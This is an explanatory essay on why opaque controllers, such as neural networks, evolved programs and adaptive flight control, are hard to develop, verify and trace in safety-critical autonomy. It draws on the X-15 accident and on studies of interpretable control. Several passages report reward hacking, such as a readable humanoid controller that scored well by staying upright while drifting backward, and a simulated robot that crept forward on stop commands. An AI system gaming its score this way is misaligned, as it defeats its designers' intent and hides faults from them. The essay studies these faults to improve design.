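# Opaque learned and continuous controllers in safety-critical autonomy: why they are hard to develop, control and formally analyse

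## What is claimed about opaque controllers

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as how hard to brake or which way to steer. People call a controller opaque when they cannot tell from its inner workings why it chose a command. The term is most often applied to neural networks, which compute a command through layers of simple units whose numerical weights come from training rather than from a programmer. People also apply it to programs produced by evolutionary search and to some large control systems that engineers designed by hand. Opacity matters most when such a controller runs an aircraft, a car or a robot with no human ready to step in, because someone then has to decide whether the machine may operate at all.

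Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, put the case in a short passage. Systems run by neural networks, genetic algorithms or complex control systems can all act autonomously, they write, yet the reasons for their actions are often opaque, and because of this such systems are "very difficult to develop, control, and analyze". A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps, mixes and mutates the best-scoring candidates over many generations; what ends up in the machine is the winning candidate, not the search. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

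1. A machine under one of these controllers can act autonomously.
2. The reasons for its actions are often opaque.
3. Anyone who develops, controls or analyses an autonomous machine needs those reasons, or finds the work very difficult without them.
4. So such machines are very difficult to develop, control and analyse.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster leave step 3 unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. The conclusion also omits the word "often", so a fair reading limits it to systems that really are opaque. It also claims that opacity causes the difficulty. But a neural network may be hard to analyse because it is large, or because nobody can describe the weather and traffic it will meet. If a readable controller of the same size on the same road would be just as hard to analyse, opacity is not the source of the difficulty.

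### Controller, plant and closed loop

Cruise control in a car has all the basic parts. The controller measures the speed and sets the throttle. Control engineers call the car itself the plant, meaning the physical thing under control together with the equations that describe how it moves. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, model a 1,600 kg car with Newton's law:

m · dv/dt = F − F_d

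Here v is the speed, F is the push from the engine, which depends on the throttle, and F_d combines gravity on the slope, rolling friction and air drag. Their controller is a formula with two terms:

u = k_p · (v_ref − v) + k_i · ∫(v_ref − v) dt

The throttle u runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and v_ref is the speed the driver set. The k_p term responds to the current speed error. The k_i term adds up past error, so the throttle keeps opening as long as the car is too slow.

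The throttle affects the car's speed, and the controller adjusts the throttle in response to that speed. Because controller and plant form a closed loop, an engineer has to analyse them together to predict what the car will do. In Murray and Åström's simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s meets a 4-degree hill. The throttle goes from 0.17 to almost fully open, the speed error stays under 1 m/s, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

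*Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2023) distinguishes automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. Automatic systems follow a script, adaptive systems adjust to their surroundings through feedback, and autonomous systems make their own decisions and act on them without human intervention. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a legged robot walking in a straight line. The robot is adaptive if it takes shorter steps on ice and lifts its feet higher on sand, and autonomous if it can also turn aside to examine an object of interest. By the same test, a car that holds its speed is adaptive and a car that decides when to overtake is autonomous, though Dennis and Fisher grant that the border is often hard to draw.

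That definition does not quite fit the "complex control systems" in the 2013 list, since a control system that only adjusts itself makes no decisions. The list was referring to a design in which one large control system handles both high-level decisions and fine adjustments. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, discuss the usual form, the hybrid automaton, which is a set of modes, each with its own equations of motion, plus conditions for jumping between them. Cruising, overtaking and emergency braking could be three modes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue that as the modes and jumps multiply, decision-making and continuous control become hard to separate, and it becomes hard to extract an explanation of why the system made a decision.

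### Specification, testing and proof

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, destroy equipment or harm the environment. The machine-learning researcher Nusser, whom Luke Muehlhauser quotes in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), adds that in such settings nobody can put a wrong decision right afterwards, in many cases. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety; Muehlhauser then ran it.)

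Checking such a system starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A specification for the cruise controller might require that the speed error never exceed 1 m/s on any slope up to 4 degrees. Testing runs the system on chosen cases and compares the results with the specification. The hill above is one test. Murray and Åström also test cars of 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 kg on a hill, but strictly speaking those tests don't prove anything about a car of 1,900 kg.

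Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification in every case covered. A small proof of this kind is possible here. Near 20 m/s, on a road of constant slope, a simplified version of the loop behaves according to the polynomial

s² + (a + b·k_p)·s + b·k_i

where a = 0.010 and b = 1.32 describe the car. With k_p = 0.5 and k_i = 0.1 this comes to s² + 0.67s + 0.13. Both coefficients are positive, so both roots have negative real parts, and in this model every speed error dies away, whatever its starting size. No number of test runs could cover as much.

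The proof holds only if the throttle never reaches its limit, but on a 6-degree hill it does. The k_i term keeps adding up error while the throttle is fully open, so the controller holds the throttle open for too long after the car has regained its speed. Engineers call this windup, and Murray and Åström add a correction for it. Dennis and Fisher use "validation" for the separate question of whether the product meets the real need. A proof about speed error does not settle that question, because it does not show whether the car will avoid a lorry in front.

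### Why anyone asks "why"

Engineers ask what ordinary software does and when it does it. For autonomous software, Fisher, Dennis and Webster add the question of why it chooses to do it. Suppose cruise control switches off when the driver touches the brake. An investigator can find the line of code responsible and the requirement behind it, which somebody wrote for a reason. Now suppose an autonomous car waits at a junction for a minute, in a combination of circumstances that nobody listed in advance. If its controller is a trained network, the designers wrote the training procedure and the scoring rule but did not specify this choice. Unless the system stores a reason in some recoverable form, there may be no reason for an investigator to find.

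Dennis, Fisher and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting a system that can explain itself. Users come to accept such a system, and after an accident or near miss its operator may have to report to the authorities what information it had and what it was trying to achieve. They propose giving the important decisions to a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

These grounds support step 3 of the argument better for some tasks than for others. An accident report has to include the reasons for what the machine did, but the proof about the cruise controller used a formula and two constants, and no reasons. So the missing premise is much stronger for explaining a machine's conduct than for analysing it. Whether it holds for development and control depends on exactly what the engineer cannot see.

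### Four senses of "opaque"

The vocabulary here is loose. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes it as ill-defined and too often treated as a single property. Some opacity also lies with the people rather than the machine. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, review the philosophical literature, including Burrell's division of the sources of opacity into complexity, technical illiteracy and secrecy. Access to the code cures secrecy, and training cures illiteracy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points to the harder case, in which even a competent person cannot interrogate a system because it has too many connections and weights. For that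 person, with full access, "opaque" can still mean four things:

- A controller is unreadable when nobody can tell from its workings what the parts contribute to the output.
- It is untraceable when nobody can connect its choices to a goal and to the information it had.
- It is unpredictable when nobody can tell in advance what it will do in a given situation.
- It is unprovable when nobody can establish anything useful about it for all the cases that matter.

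*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a neural network is mathematically fully transparent, because anyone can print every weight. The resulting formula is still unreadable because it lacks an interpretation in terms of the thing it models.

A system can meet some of the four conditions without meeting the others. A Braitenberg vehicle, an imaginary robot from a 1984 thought experiment, can have just two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. It turns towards a lamp and drives at it as if in pursuit. Anyone can read the wiring and predict the path, but the turns cannot be traced to a goal because the vehicle contains none. Conversely, a pilot who diverts to another airport can name the goal and the information behind the decision, although nobody can read either from the pilot's neurons. Lipton observes that people's explanations of their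 own decisions probably do not reveal the mechanism, so tracing the decision to its reasons depends on the accuracy of the pilot's account.

A controller with a readable rule can also be hard to predict. A toy controller, for example, might compute each throttle setting x from the last one by the rule x → 4x(1 − x). The rule is easy to apply, but a small error in x doubles, on average, at every step, so an observer who knows the setting to one part in a million can no longer predict it after about twenty steps. One can still prove that the throttle never leaves its permitted range of 0 to 1, because x(1 − x) lies between 0 and ¼ for any x in that range.

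Unreadable components can also be formally verified. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables on the seabed, for which engineers verified the neural networks that label sonar images. These networks do not steer the vehicle, but they are as hard to read as networks that do. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher what would happen to the transparency of a rational agent with 100,000 rules. Fisher answered that the rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but the proof methods scale badly. A very large agent could therefore be readable but impractical to verify.

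Doboszewski and Elder discuss software that reconstructs images of black holes from sparse telescope data. They argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. There is less opportunity for such checks with a controller, because a braking command takes effect at once, whereas astronomers can compare rival images for months before publishing one.

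This raises a doubt about the 2013 argument. In step 2, "opaque" means that a system's reasons can't be traced. But part of the conclusion is about analysis, where the problem would be that the system's properties can't be proved. The first doesn't imply the second, since the throttle rule contains no reasons to trace and can still be analysed with a two-line proof.

### The common view and two doubts about it

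The claim was part of a broader view that Muehlhauser described the same year without fully endorsing. Black-box testing, which checks only inputs and outputs, can give some confidence in a system, but people can run further checks if they can inspect the system itself. The most capable AI methods tend to be among the least transparent, while logic-based methods are more transparent but less widely used.

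Windup illustrates the part about inspection. Tests on hills of up to 4 degrees would not reveal it, but an engineer who reads the formula can see that one term adds up error without limit, and so has reason to ask what happens when the throttle is already wide open. The trade-off between capability and transparency is less certain, but Farrell and colleagues, whose workshop included both Dennis and Fisher, still describe symbolic methods as often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned methods as typically more scalable.

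Muehlhauser himself doubted whether a method's family predicts its transparency. A probability network and a set of logical rules can in principle express the same model, and a probability network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be as obscure as a large neural network. Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a deep enough tree is harder to understand than a compact neural network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), however, reports that studies with human subjects have consistently favoured trees over neural controllers.

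In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small controllers to imitate expert neural networks on simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The controllers were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. The researchers estimated how easily a person could follow each controller, without testing human readers, by measuring the time it took to compute an action and its program's size in bytes. No type of controller gave the best balance of performance and interpretability across tasks, and a more interpretable controller sometimes performed better. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between interpretability and performance, but it comes mostly from easy problems. On the simulated robots and Atari games, the imitators on average performed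 well below the experts.

Muehlhauser also questioned how much transparency belongs to the system itself and how much to the tools people use to inspect it. He cites Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because of an unclear display on the warship's missile system. Kohler and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. When they measured controllers as ordinary library code, those within one family scored almost the same, however many parameters they had. Size affected the scores as user studies would suggest only after the researchers rewrote every controller as step-by-step arithmetic. For a linear controller that steers a toy car up a hill, this replaced a call to a stored file with three short lines that anyone can check by hand. Rewriting a large neural network in the same way would produce a very long list of multiplications.

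## Choosing a controller and seeing in what sense it is opaque

### One braking decision in four designs

A car travels at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle d = 50 m ahead. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², so it needs at least v²/(2·8) = 25 m to stop. The controller has to determine when the car brakes and how hard. Suppose the sensors measure v and d without error and the brakes respond at once. An engineer could still choose between very different designs.

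A written rule might be "to avoid a collision, brake fully when the obstacle is closer than one and a half times the shortest stopping distance". At 20 m/s, with full braking of 8 m/s², the shortest stopping distance is 25 m, so the threshold is 37.5 m. The car does not brake at 50 m, brakes fully from 37.5 m and stops 12.5 m short of the obstacle. Anyone can read the rule and predict the result. If the car logs the rule and the measured distance, an investigator can also see the goal and the information behind the choice.

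The rule is also easy to analyse, and doing so reveals a fault. Suppose the controller checks the distance ten times a second. Between checks the car covers 0.1·v metres, so it can start braking that much too late. The margin in the rule is half the stopping distance, or v²/32, which covers the delay only at 3.2 m/s or more. At lower speeds the car can use up the whole margin between two checks and touch the obstacle. Tests at 20 m/s would not reveal this fault. Adding 10 cm to the threshold fixes it at every speed.

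A feedback formula works differently. It continuously computes the deceleration that would bring the car to rest over the remaining distance:

a = v²/(2d)

At 50 m this gives 400/100 = 4 m/s². If the brakes deliver exactly that, the command stays at 4 m/s² until the car stops at the obstacle (a real design would subtract a safety gap from d). If worn brakes deliver 10% less than the command, a controller that computed 4 m/s² once and held it would hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The formula uses fresh measurements, so its command rises to 4.7 m/s² at 10 m and 5.9 m/s² at 1 m, and the car stops within a few centimetres of the intended point. An engineer can read the formula and predict and prove this behaviour, but the goal of stopping at the obstacle is in the designer's derivation, which is not stored in the car, and not in the formula itself.

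A small neural network might take v and d as inputs, pass them through eight common ReLU neurons, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, and output one command. It has 33 adjustable numbers, which training changes until the commands match recorded human braking. At 20 m/s and 50 m, the trained network might command 4.1 m/s². One neuron might compute max(0, 0.21v − 0.06d − 0.4), which is 0.8 here, and add 1.5 times that, or 1.2 m/s², to the command. Nobody can say what feature of the situation this 1.2 m/s² stands for. The closest thing to a reason for the 4.1 m/s² command is that drivers in the data braked about that hard.

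The network is still small enough to analyse completely. Each neuron switches between off and on at a straight line in the plane of v and d, and eight lines cut a plane into at most 37 pieces. Within each piece the command is a linear formula. An engineer can check each formula or plot the whole controller as a surface. Neither method is practical for a network that takes in a camera image with thousands of pixels.

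In the last design, a genetic algorithm sets the same 33 numbers. It starts with perhaps a hundred random lists, tests each in simulated drives towards obstacles, and breeds new lists from those that score best. The designer supplies a scoring rule instead of examples. If the rule counts only collisions, a network that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 m and stops 25 m short scores as well as one that brakes gently, and nobody can tell at a glance from the weights which behaviour the search produced. Otherwise the evolved network is as opaque as the trained one, because they have the same form.

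| Design | Unreadable? | Untraceable? | Unpredictable? | Unprovable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | No | No, if the car logs the rule and its inputs | No | No |
| Feedback formula | No | Yes, though the design documents can supply the goal | No | No |
| Network fitted to driving data | Yes | Yes | Not at 33 numbers; yes, in practice, for large networks in new situations | Not at 33 numbers; harder as the network grows |
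| Network with evolved weights | Yes | Yes, though the score gives a partial goal | As for the fitted network | As for the fitted network |

### Gains, margins and controllers that change themselves

The braking formula is a continuous controller, meaning that it computes a command from measured quantities, with no discrete goals or rules. Like the cruise controller, most such controllers use feedback. The gain is the number that sets the strength of the correction.

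A control loop can become unstable if the controller's gain is too high. Suppose the controller measures an error once per tick and removes a fraction k of it by the next tick, where k is the gain. Each tick then multiplies the error by 1 − k. With k = 0.5 the error halves at every tick, with k = 2 it changes sign but stays the same size, and above 2 it grows. A gain of 0.5 could therefore rise fourfold before the loop stopped settling, and engineers call that factor the gain margin. Delay reduces the margin. If each correction uses a measurement that is one tick old, the limit on k falls from 2 to 1 and the margin from four to two. Engineers use stability margins like this to judge how wrong their model of the plant can be before the loop becomes unstable.

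In an aircraft, the plant changes during flight. The same movement of a control surface has a strong effect in dense air and almost none in thin air, so a gain that suits one altitude is wrong at another. In gain scheduling, engineers compute suitable gains for many combinations of speed and altitude and store them in a table, where the controller looks them up in flight. The table is readable and each entry has a margin, but fast changes between entries need a separate argument. Adaptive control replaces the table with a rule that adjusts the gains based on the aircraft's observed response. The usual margin calculation applies once the gains settle, but not while they are changing, because the loop is then nonlinear.

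At every tick, model predictive control uses a model of the plant to compare possible sequences of future commands. It picks the sequence that minimises an objective while respecting all limits, applies the first command and starts again. If the braking car must stop before the obstacle and the objective is its hardest braking, the controller brakes at a steady 4 m/s², as the formula does. Unlike the formula, the controller contains something like a goal, and the plans it rejected help to explain its choice. It can also be harder to read, because with a complicated model no short expression links the measurements to the command.

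Fisher, Dennis and Webster list complex control systems as opaque, but later in the same article they count analytic techniques for continuous dynamics among the well-known and trusted approaches. These statements are compatible if they concern systems with different jobs. The trusted techniques deal with an autopilot that flies to a destination someone else has chosen, while the description of control systems as opaque concerns a system that also chooses the destination.

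On that reading, the article does not contradict itself, but the doubt about analysis also gains a practical example, since engineers routinely analyse autopilots, which produce no reasons for their actions. But engineers cannot trust every continuous controller equally. A fatal accident in 1967 involved one that made no high-level decisions and whose working principle engineers could understand.

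### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. The third aircraft carried the MH-96, an adaptive flight controller described in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). For each stick movement, a simple model gave the pitch or roll rate that a well-behaved aircraft would have. The controller compared this with the actual rate and moved the tail surfaces to remove the difference. It raised its gain until the loop just began to oscillate, then held the oscillation below a set size. This let it keep the gain close to the highest usable value without measuring the air outside.

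Pilots benefited from this most during re-entry, when the air thickens quickly, because the MH-96 damped unwanted motion earlier than the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft. But the gain was often wrong. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could lower it when the aircraft most needed it high. At other times it stayed too high, and the electronics then commanded the tail surfaces to move faster than their limit of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so reaching the limit in one could leave no capacity to control the other. NASA reports that engineers had recognised early in development that large commands could exceed the surfaces' maximum speed.

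On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight almost second by second. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported computer and instrument warning lights, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre the nose began to drift to the right. At the top of the climb the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course, and soon it was descending sideways.

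Adams had switched his attitude indicator to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and his corrections suggest that he read it as if it were in its normal mode. NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biographical page, follows the original accident board in saying that the instruments worked accurately and that Adams missed the drift through distraction, misreading and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the equipment. They found no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, and note that he had no reliable backup information at high altitude once the computer malfunctioned. Ground controllers had no heading display, and told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

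He could see even less of what the MH-96 was doing. According to NASA's 1971 report, pilots usually could not feel when its gain was wrong, and they generally did not notice failures in its electronics because backup channels and gain adjustments compensated for them. Its automatic trim made the aircraft easier to fly, but also removed cues that pilots normally use to judge speed and the position of flaps or landing gear.

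The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, from which Adams had a good chance of recovering. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The controller explains the break-up and contributed to the trouble before it, but it does not explain the electrical fault, the confusing display or the decision to continue the flight. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to loads from the oscillation, but conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small steering rockets, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*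 (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures and to oversights in the design of the pilot's interface.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the first and only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident is little evidence for judging adaptive controllers in general. Limit cycles also occurred without adaptive control. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) had already reported one with the X-15's ordinary stability system. NASA later used ideas from the MH-96 in its Space Launch System rocket, according to its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

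Most importantly for the 2013 argument, engineers could read the rule that set the gain and knew that the system tended to oscillate. It was hard to work out how a changing gain, slack in the linkages and slow actuators would interact in an unusual dive. Explanations from the controller would not have made that calculation easier. A heading display on the ground, or a clear warning that the gain was wrong, might have helped more.

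### What an evolutionary search leaves in the machine

A genetic algorithm can evolve network weights, rules, formulas, program code or even electronic circuits, like the one Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s. How opaque the winning controller is depends mainly on what the search varies, so an engineer cannot judge its opacity just from knowing that a genetic algorithm produced it.

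Even evolved networks can sometimes be analysed. In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993) evolved networks for a simulated two-wheeled robot with bumpers and whiskers in a round arena. The score rewarded time spent near the centre without specifying how to get there. After about 20 generations, the best network had 14 neurons connected in a tangle of loops. The researchers removed neurons with no outgoing links, plotted the activity of the rest, and discarded those that played no part in the behaviour.

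They could explain the circuit that remained. One neuron fed back on itself through several loops, so its own random noise quickly drove it to full output. This ran the right wheel at full speed and the left at half speed, and the robot moved in a wide circle. When it touched a wall, a signal put the left wheel into full reverse and shut off the self-exciting neuron, which stopped the right wheel. The robot turned sharply away and resumed circling. About 50 generations later, the best network used noise more subtly. One neuron's output varied between about 0.55 and 0.79, and the right wheel switched from half to full speed at 0.67. The robot therefore alternated between curves and straight runs, which kept it away from the walls for longer.

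This is good evidence that evolved networks can be understood, but the networks were tiny and the method relied on patient work by hand. Evolved programs can also be hard to understand. Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Muehlhauser's survey for MIRI, observed in 1998 that they are often long and full of irrelevant parts, and that working out the core by hand is sometimes almost impossible.

Recent searches avoid much of this clutter by using a large language model, an AI system that writes text and code, to propose the variations. Guo, Li and colleagues evolved Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft in *Code Evolution for Control* (2026). They compared the best program with a neural network of about 10,000 weights trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method. The program has 59 lines and landed successfully in 70% of attempts, against 60% for the network.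 The program's average reward was lower, at 144 against 214, because it tended either to succeed clearly or to fail badly.

The difference in success rate may mean little. Guo and colleagues scored each candidate on only ten landings, and if the percentages come from a sample of that size, the program succeeded just one more time. The same search with about a quarter of the budget averaged 40%. The gain in readability is more certain. In the paper's simplified excerpt, the program tests the falling speed before the tilt, so a spacecraft that is falling fast fires its main engine even when it is leaning over. A reviewer can quickly spot that and ask whether it is safe. The language model that wrote the code is unreadable, but it does not run in the spacecraft.

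### Do readable controllers perform worse?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. Rudin held that on structured data with meaningful variables, readable models usually lose little or no accuracy, and their builders can find and correct mistakes more easily. Rudin was disputing the trade-off between capability and transparency that Muehlhauser described for MIRI. Defenders of neural networks reply that many inputs, such as camera pixels, mean nothing individually. The braking example supports Rudin's argument, since speed and distance are meaningful variables and a one-line formula is enough.

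Results on harder control problems also give Rudin some support. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write explicit control laws for 13 simulated fluid problems, such as reducing drag in a turbulent channel. The agents had the same simulation budget as the neural controllers. The agents' laws beat the best neural controller on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three. For a liquid film flowing down a wall, the winning law measures the shape of each wave upstream, waits 11 time steps for the wave to arrive, and then acts. An engineer can follow that structure, although Garnier and colleagues warn against reading physical meaning into the exact coefficients.

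Other comparisons between programs and neural networks are more even. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, evolved readable programs that scored 0.819 on test landings, where a PPO network scored 0.846. In a car-racing game, the programs scored 96.4 and PPO scored 94.5. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write and revise programs for six Atari games. In three of the games, the programs beat a PPO network that had been trained for 20 million steps, and in the other three they lost. The programs took 11 microseconds to choose each action, compared with 77 for the network. In the tennis game Pong, one revision aimed the paddle at where the ball would be five ticks later instead of where it was, and the score rose from −8 to +18.

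Kohler and colleagues' simple imitators, by contrast, fell well short of the neural experts they copied on Atari games and simulated robots. This may be partly because an imitator has to reproduce a network's behaviour in a form that may not be able to express it, whereas *Code to Control* and the fluid study searched for good controllers directly. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) makes the same point about programs distilled from networks. An imitator's poor performance therefore does not show that no good readable controller exists.

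A high score can also mislead. For a simulated humanoid robot, Ahmed and colleagues obtained a controller that scored a respectable 473 points. But the task rewards every time step in which the robot stays up, and in a typical run the robot ended about 0.4 m behind its starting point. Although the controller was readable code, the search that produced it still exploited this flaw in the scoring.

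All these comparisons took place in simulation, and many of the readable controllers received inputs that were already meaningful. In the Atari experiments, separate software turned each frame into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Hu and colleagues' racing programs worked from images, but these were small, simple game pictures. On a real road, a braking rule can use the distance d only after another component has computed it from camera and radar signals. That component is often a neural network, so an engineer who chooses the one-line formula for the brakes may still rely on an opaque network for one of its two inputs.

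## Specifying and building a controller nobody writes line by line

An engineer who chooses a network to set the brakes, or to turn camera images into the distance d, has to specify what it must do and then get it built. In conventional safety-critical software, written records connect the specification to what is built. In its software handbook, NASA requires developers of its more critical software to link every requirement to the design, code and tests that serve it, with links that can be followed in both directions. Certifying authorities expect much the same of aircraft software.

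Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual chain. Engineers refine a high-level requirement until it is so precise that a programmer can write the code without further information. They call the result a low-level requirement, and the link to the code may be no more than a comment with the requirement's number. For the braking rule the chain might run:

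- High-level requirement: the car shall stop before a stationary obstacle.
- Low-level requirement: command full braking when d is below 1.5 · v²/16 + 0.1 metres.
- Code: one line that makes this comparison.
- Test: at 20 m/s the car brakes fully at 37.5 m and does not brake at 50 m.

If no code implements a requirement, developers have probably forgotten it. Code that serves no requirement may do something nobody asked for, so developers either remove it or write a requirement that justifies it. Testers look for such code by recording which lines never run during the tests, which is called structural coverage analysis.

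### Where the chain breaks

If the small network of 33 numbers replaces the rule, the high-level requirement and the tests on the whole car still apply. But the code is now a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and with different weights it could do another task, such as steering a boat. The braking behaviour is in the weights, and no weight has a requirement of its own. Tracing all 33 numbers to the requirement "stop before the obstacle" would not justify the value of any one of them.

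Unwanted behaviour also can't be traced to a single part of the network. Suppose the network brakes hard at 5 m/s with 80 m of clear road ahead. In a written program, a developer could delete the line that causes this. In the network, the command is a sum over neurons that also produce the correct commands in other situations. Coverage analysis doesn't help either, because a single test drive runs every line of the loop. The 2022 paper *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* describes both problems as points where machine learning is incompatible with aviation standards.

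Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the break to the missing low-level requirement. Engineers turn to a network when they have failed to divide a task into parts they can specify. If they could write the low-level requirements for recognising a pedestrian, they could write the program too. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore attribute the gap more to the tasks people give to networks than to networks themselves. This weakens the part of the 2013 argument about development. A readable pedestrian detector would have no low-level requirements either, although its developers could find the condition that failed.

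Aravantinos and Diehl replace the missing documents with everything that determines the trained network: the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration, including details such as random seeds and software versions. They also propose dividing a broad requirement such as "urban driving" into narrower items, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and linking each training image to one of them. A reviewer can then check whether the data includes roundabouts, but the links don't show what the network learned from them, and nobody can expect the network to pass every test.

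### A reward as a specification

This scheme assumes a data set with correct answers, which reinforcement learning does not have. Instead, the controller tries commands, a formula called the reward scores each step, and training adjusts the weights to raise the total score. A genetic algorithm uses a fitness score for the same purpose. The formula is usually short and readable, so a designer can check it before training starts.

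A reward function might give a car 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and deduct 4 points for a collision, which ends the trip. A completed trip scores 10, a parked car scores 0, and a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 4 = 1, so training towards this score favours the crash over staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison for nine reward formulas from published research, and seven scored the crash higher than staying parked.

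Raising C to 20 puts the crash at −15, well below the parked car. But a careless driver finishes some trips and crashes on others. If p is the chance of finishing, driving and parking score equally when

10p − 15(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.6. For every three completed trips there are two that end in a crash at 5 km, so the car covers 40 km for two crashes. A car that crashes every 21 km would therefore score better than one that stays parked. With this formula the break-even distance always equals C, so a designer who will accept one crash in 500,000 km has to set the penalty at 500,000.

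Even the strictest of the nine published formulas would allow a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One formula was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and all nine are at least five years old.

If the penalty for crashing is very large, training may settle on never moving, because an untrained driver crashes constantly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent driver, or raising the penalty as the driving improves. Designers tend to adjust the reward formula until the behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done so, and *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) suggests that much of the success with legged robots may rest on similar unreported tuning. This tuning fixes the faults that designers notice in the conditions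 they observe, but it can miss others.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reports two faults of this kind in a simulated humanoid robot 1.91 m tall. Part of the reward measured how well the robot matched a commanded speed:

r = exp(−(v_command − v)²/0.25)

When the command is to stand still, this reward is 1.00 for standing still and 0.85 for creeping forward at 0.2 m/s. At speeds near zero, the robot loses very little reward (0.0004 at 1 cm/s), so even a small benefit from moving, such as easier balance, outweighs the loss. The robot crept forward on every stop command. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

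The other fault appeared after Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist. The robot then walked with its waist turned to the 45-degree limit at every step, yet it logged a higher reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). This is one simulated robot and one line of training runs, but the mechanism is general, since nothing in the score discouraged the twist. Someone who thought to plot the waist angle could find the fault without reading the network.

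Behaviour that nobody specified can also be useful. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, 2008) describes a small wheeled robot whose fitness score rewarded speed and avoiding obstacles. Each run ended when the robot's simulated battery ran out, but driving over a black patch on the floor recharged the battery. The evolved controllers regularly returned to the patch because longer runs earned more points, although the score did not directly reward recharging. Under traceability rules, this recharging behaviour is a function without a requirement, and a developer would have to decide whether to keep it.

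### Thompson's circuit

Some researchers deliberately accepted opaque controllers. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued that the possible interactions between a robot's parts multiply too fast for a designer to foresee. They proposed evolving the controller instead, and suggested that designers might not need to analyse how it worked as long as they could judge its behaviour. A few years later Adrian Thompson, at the same university, showed how much a search based only on behaviour can find.

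In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip with 64 × 64 small logic cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves the circuit had to time.

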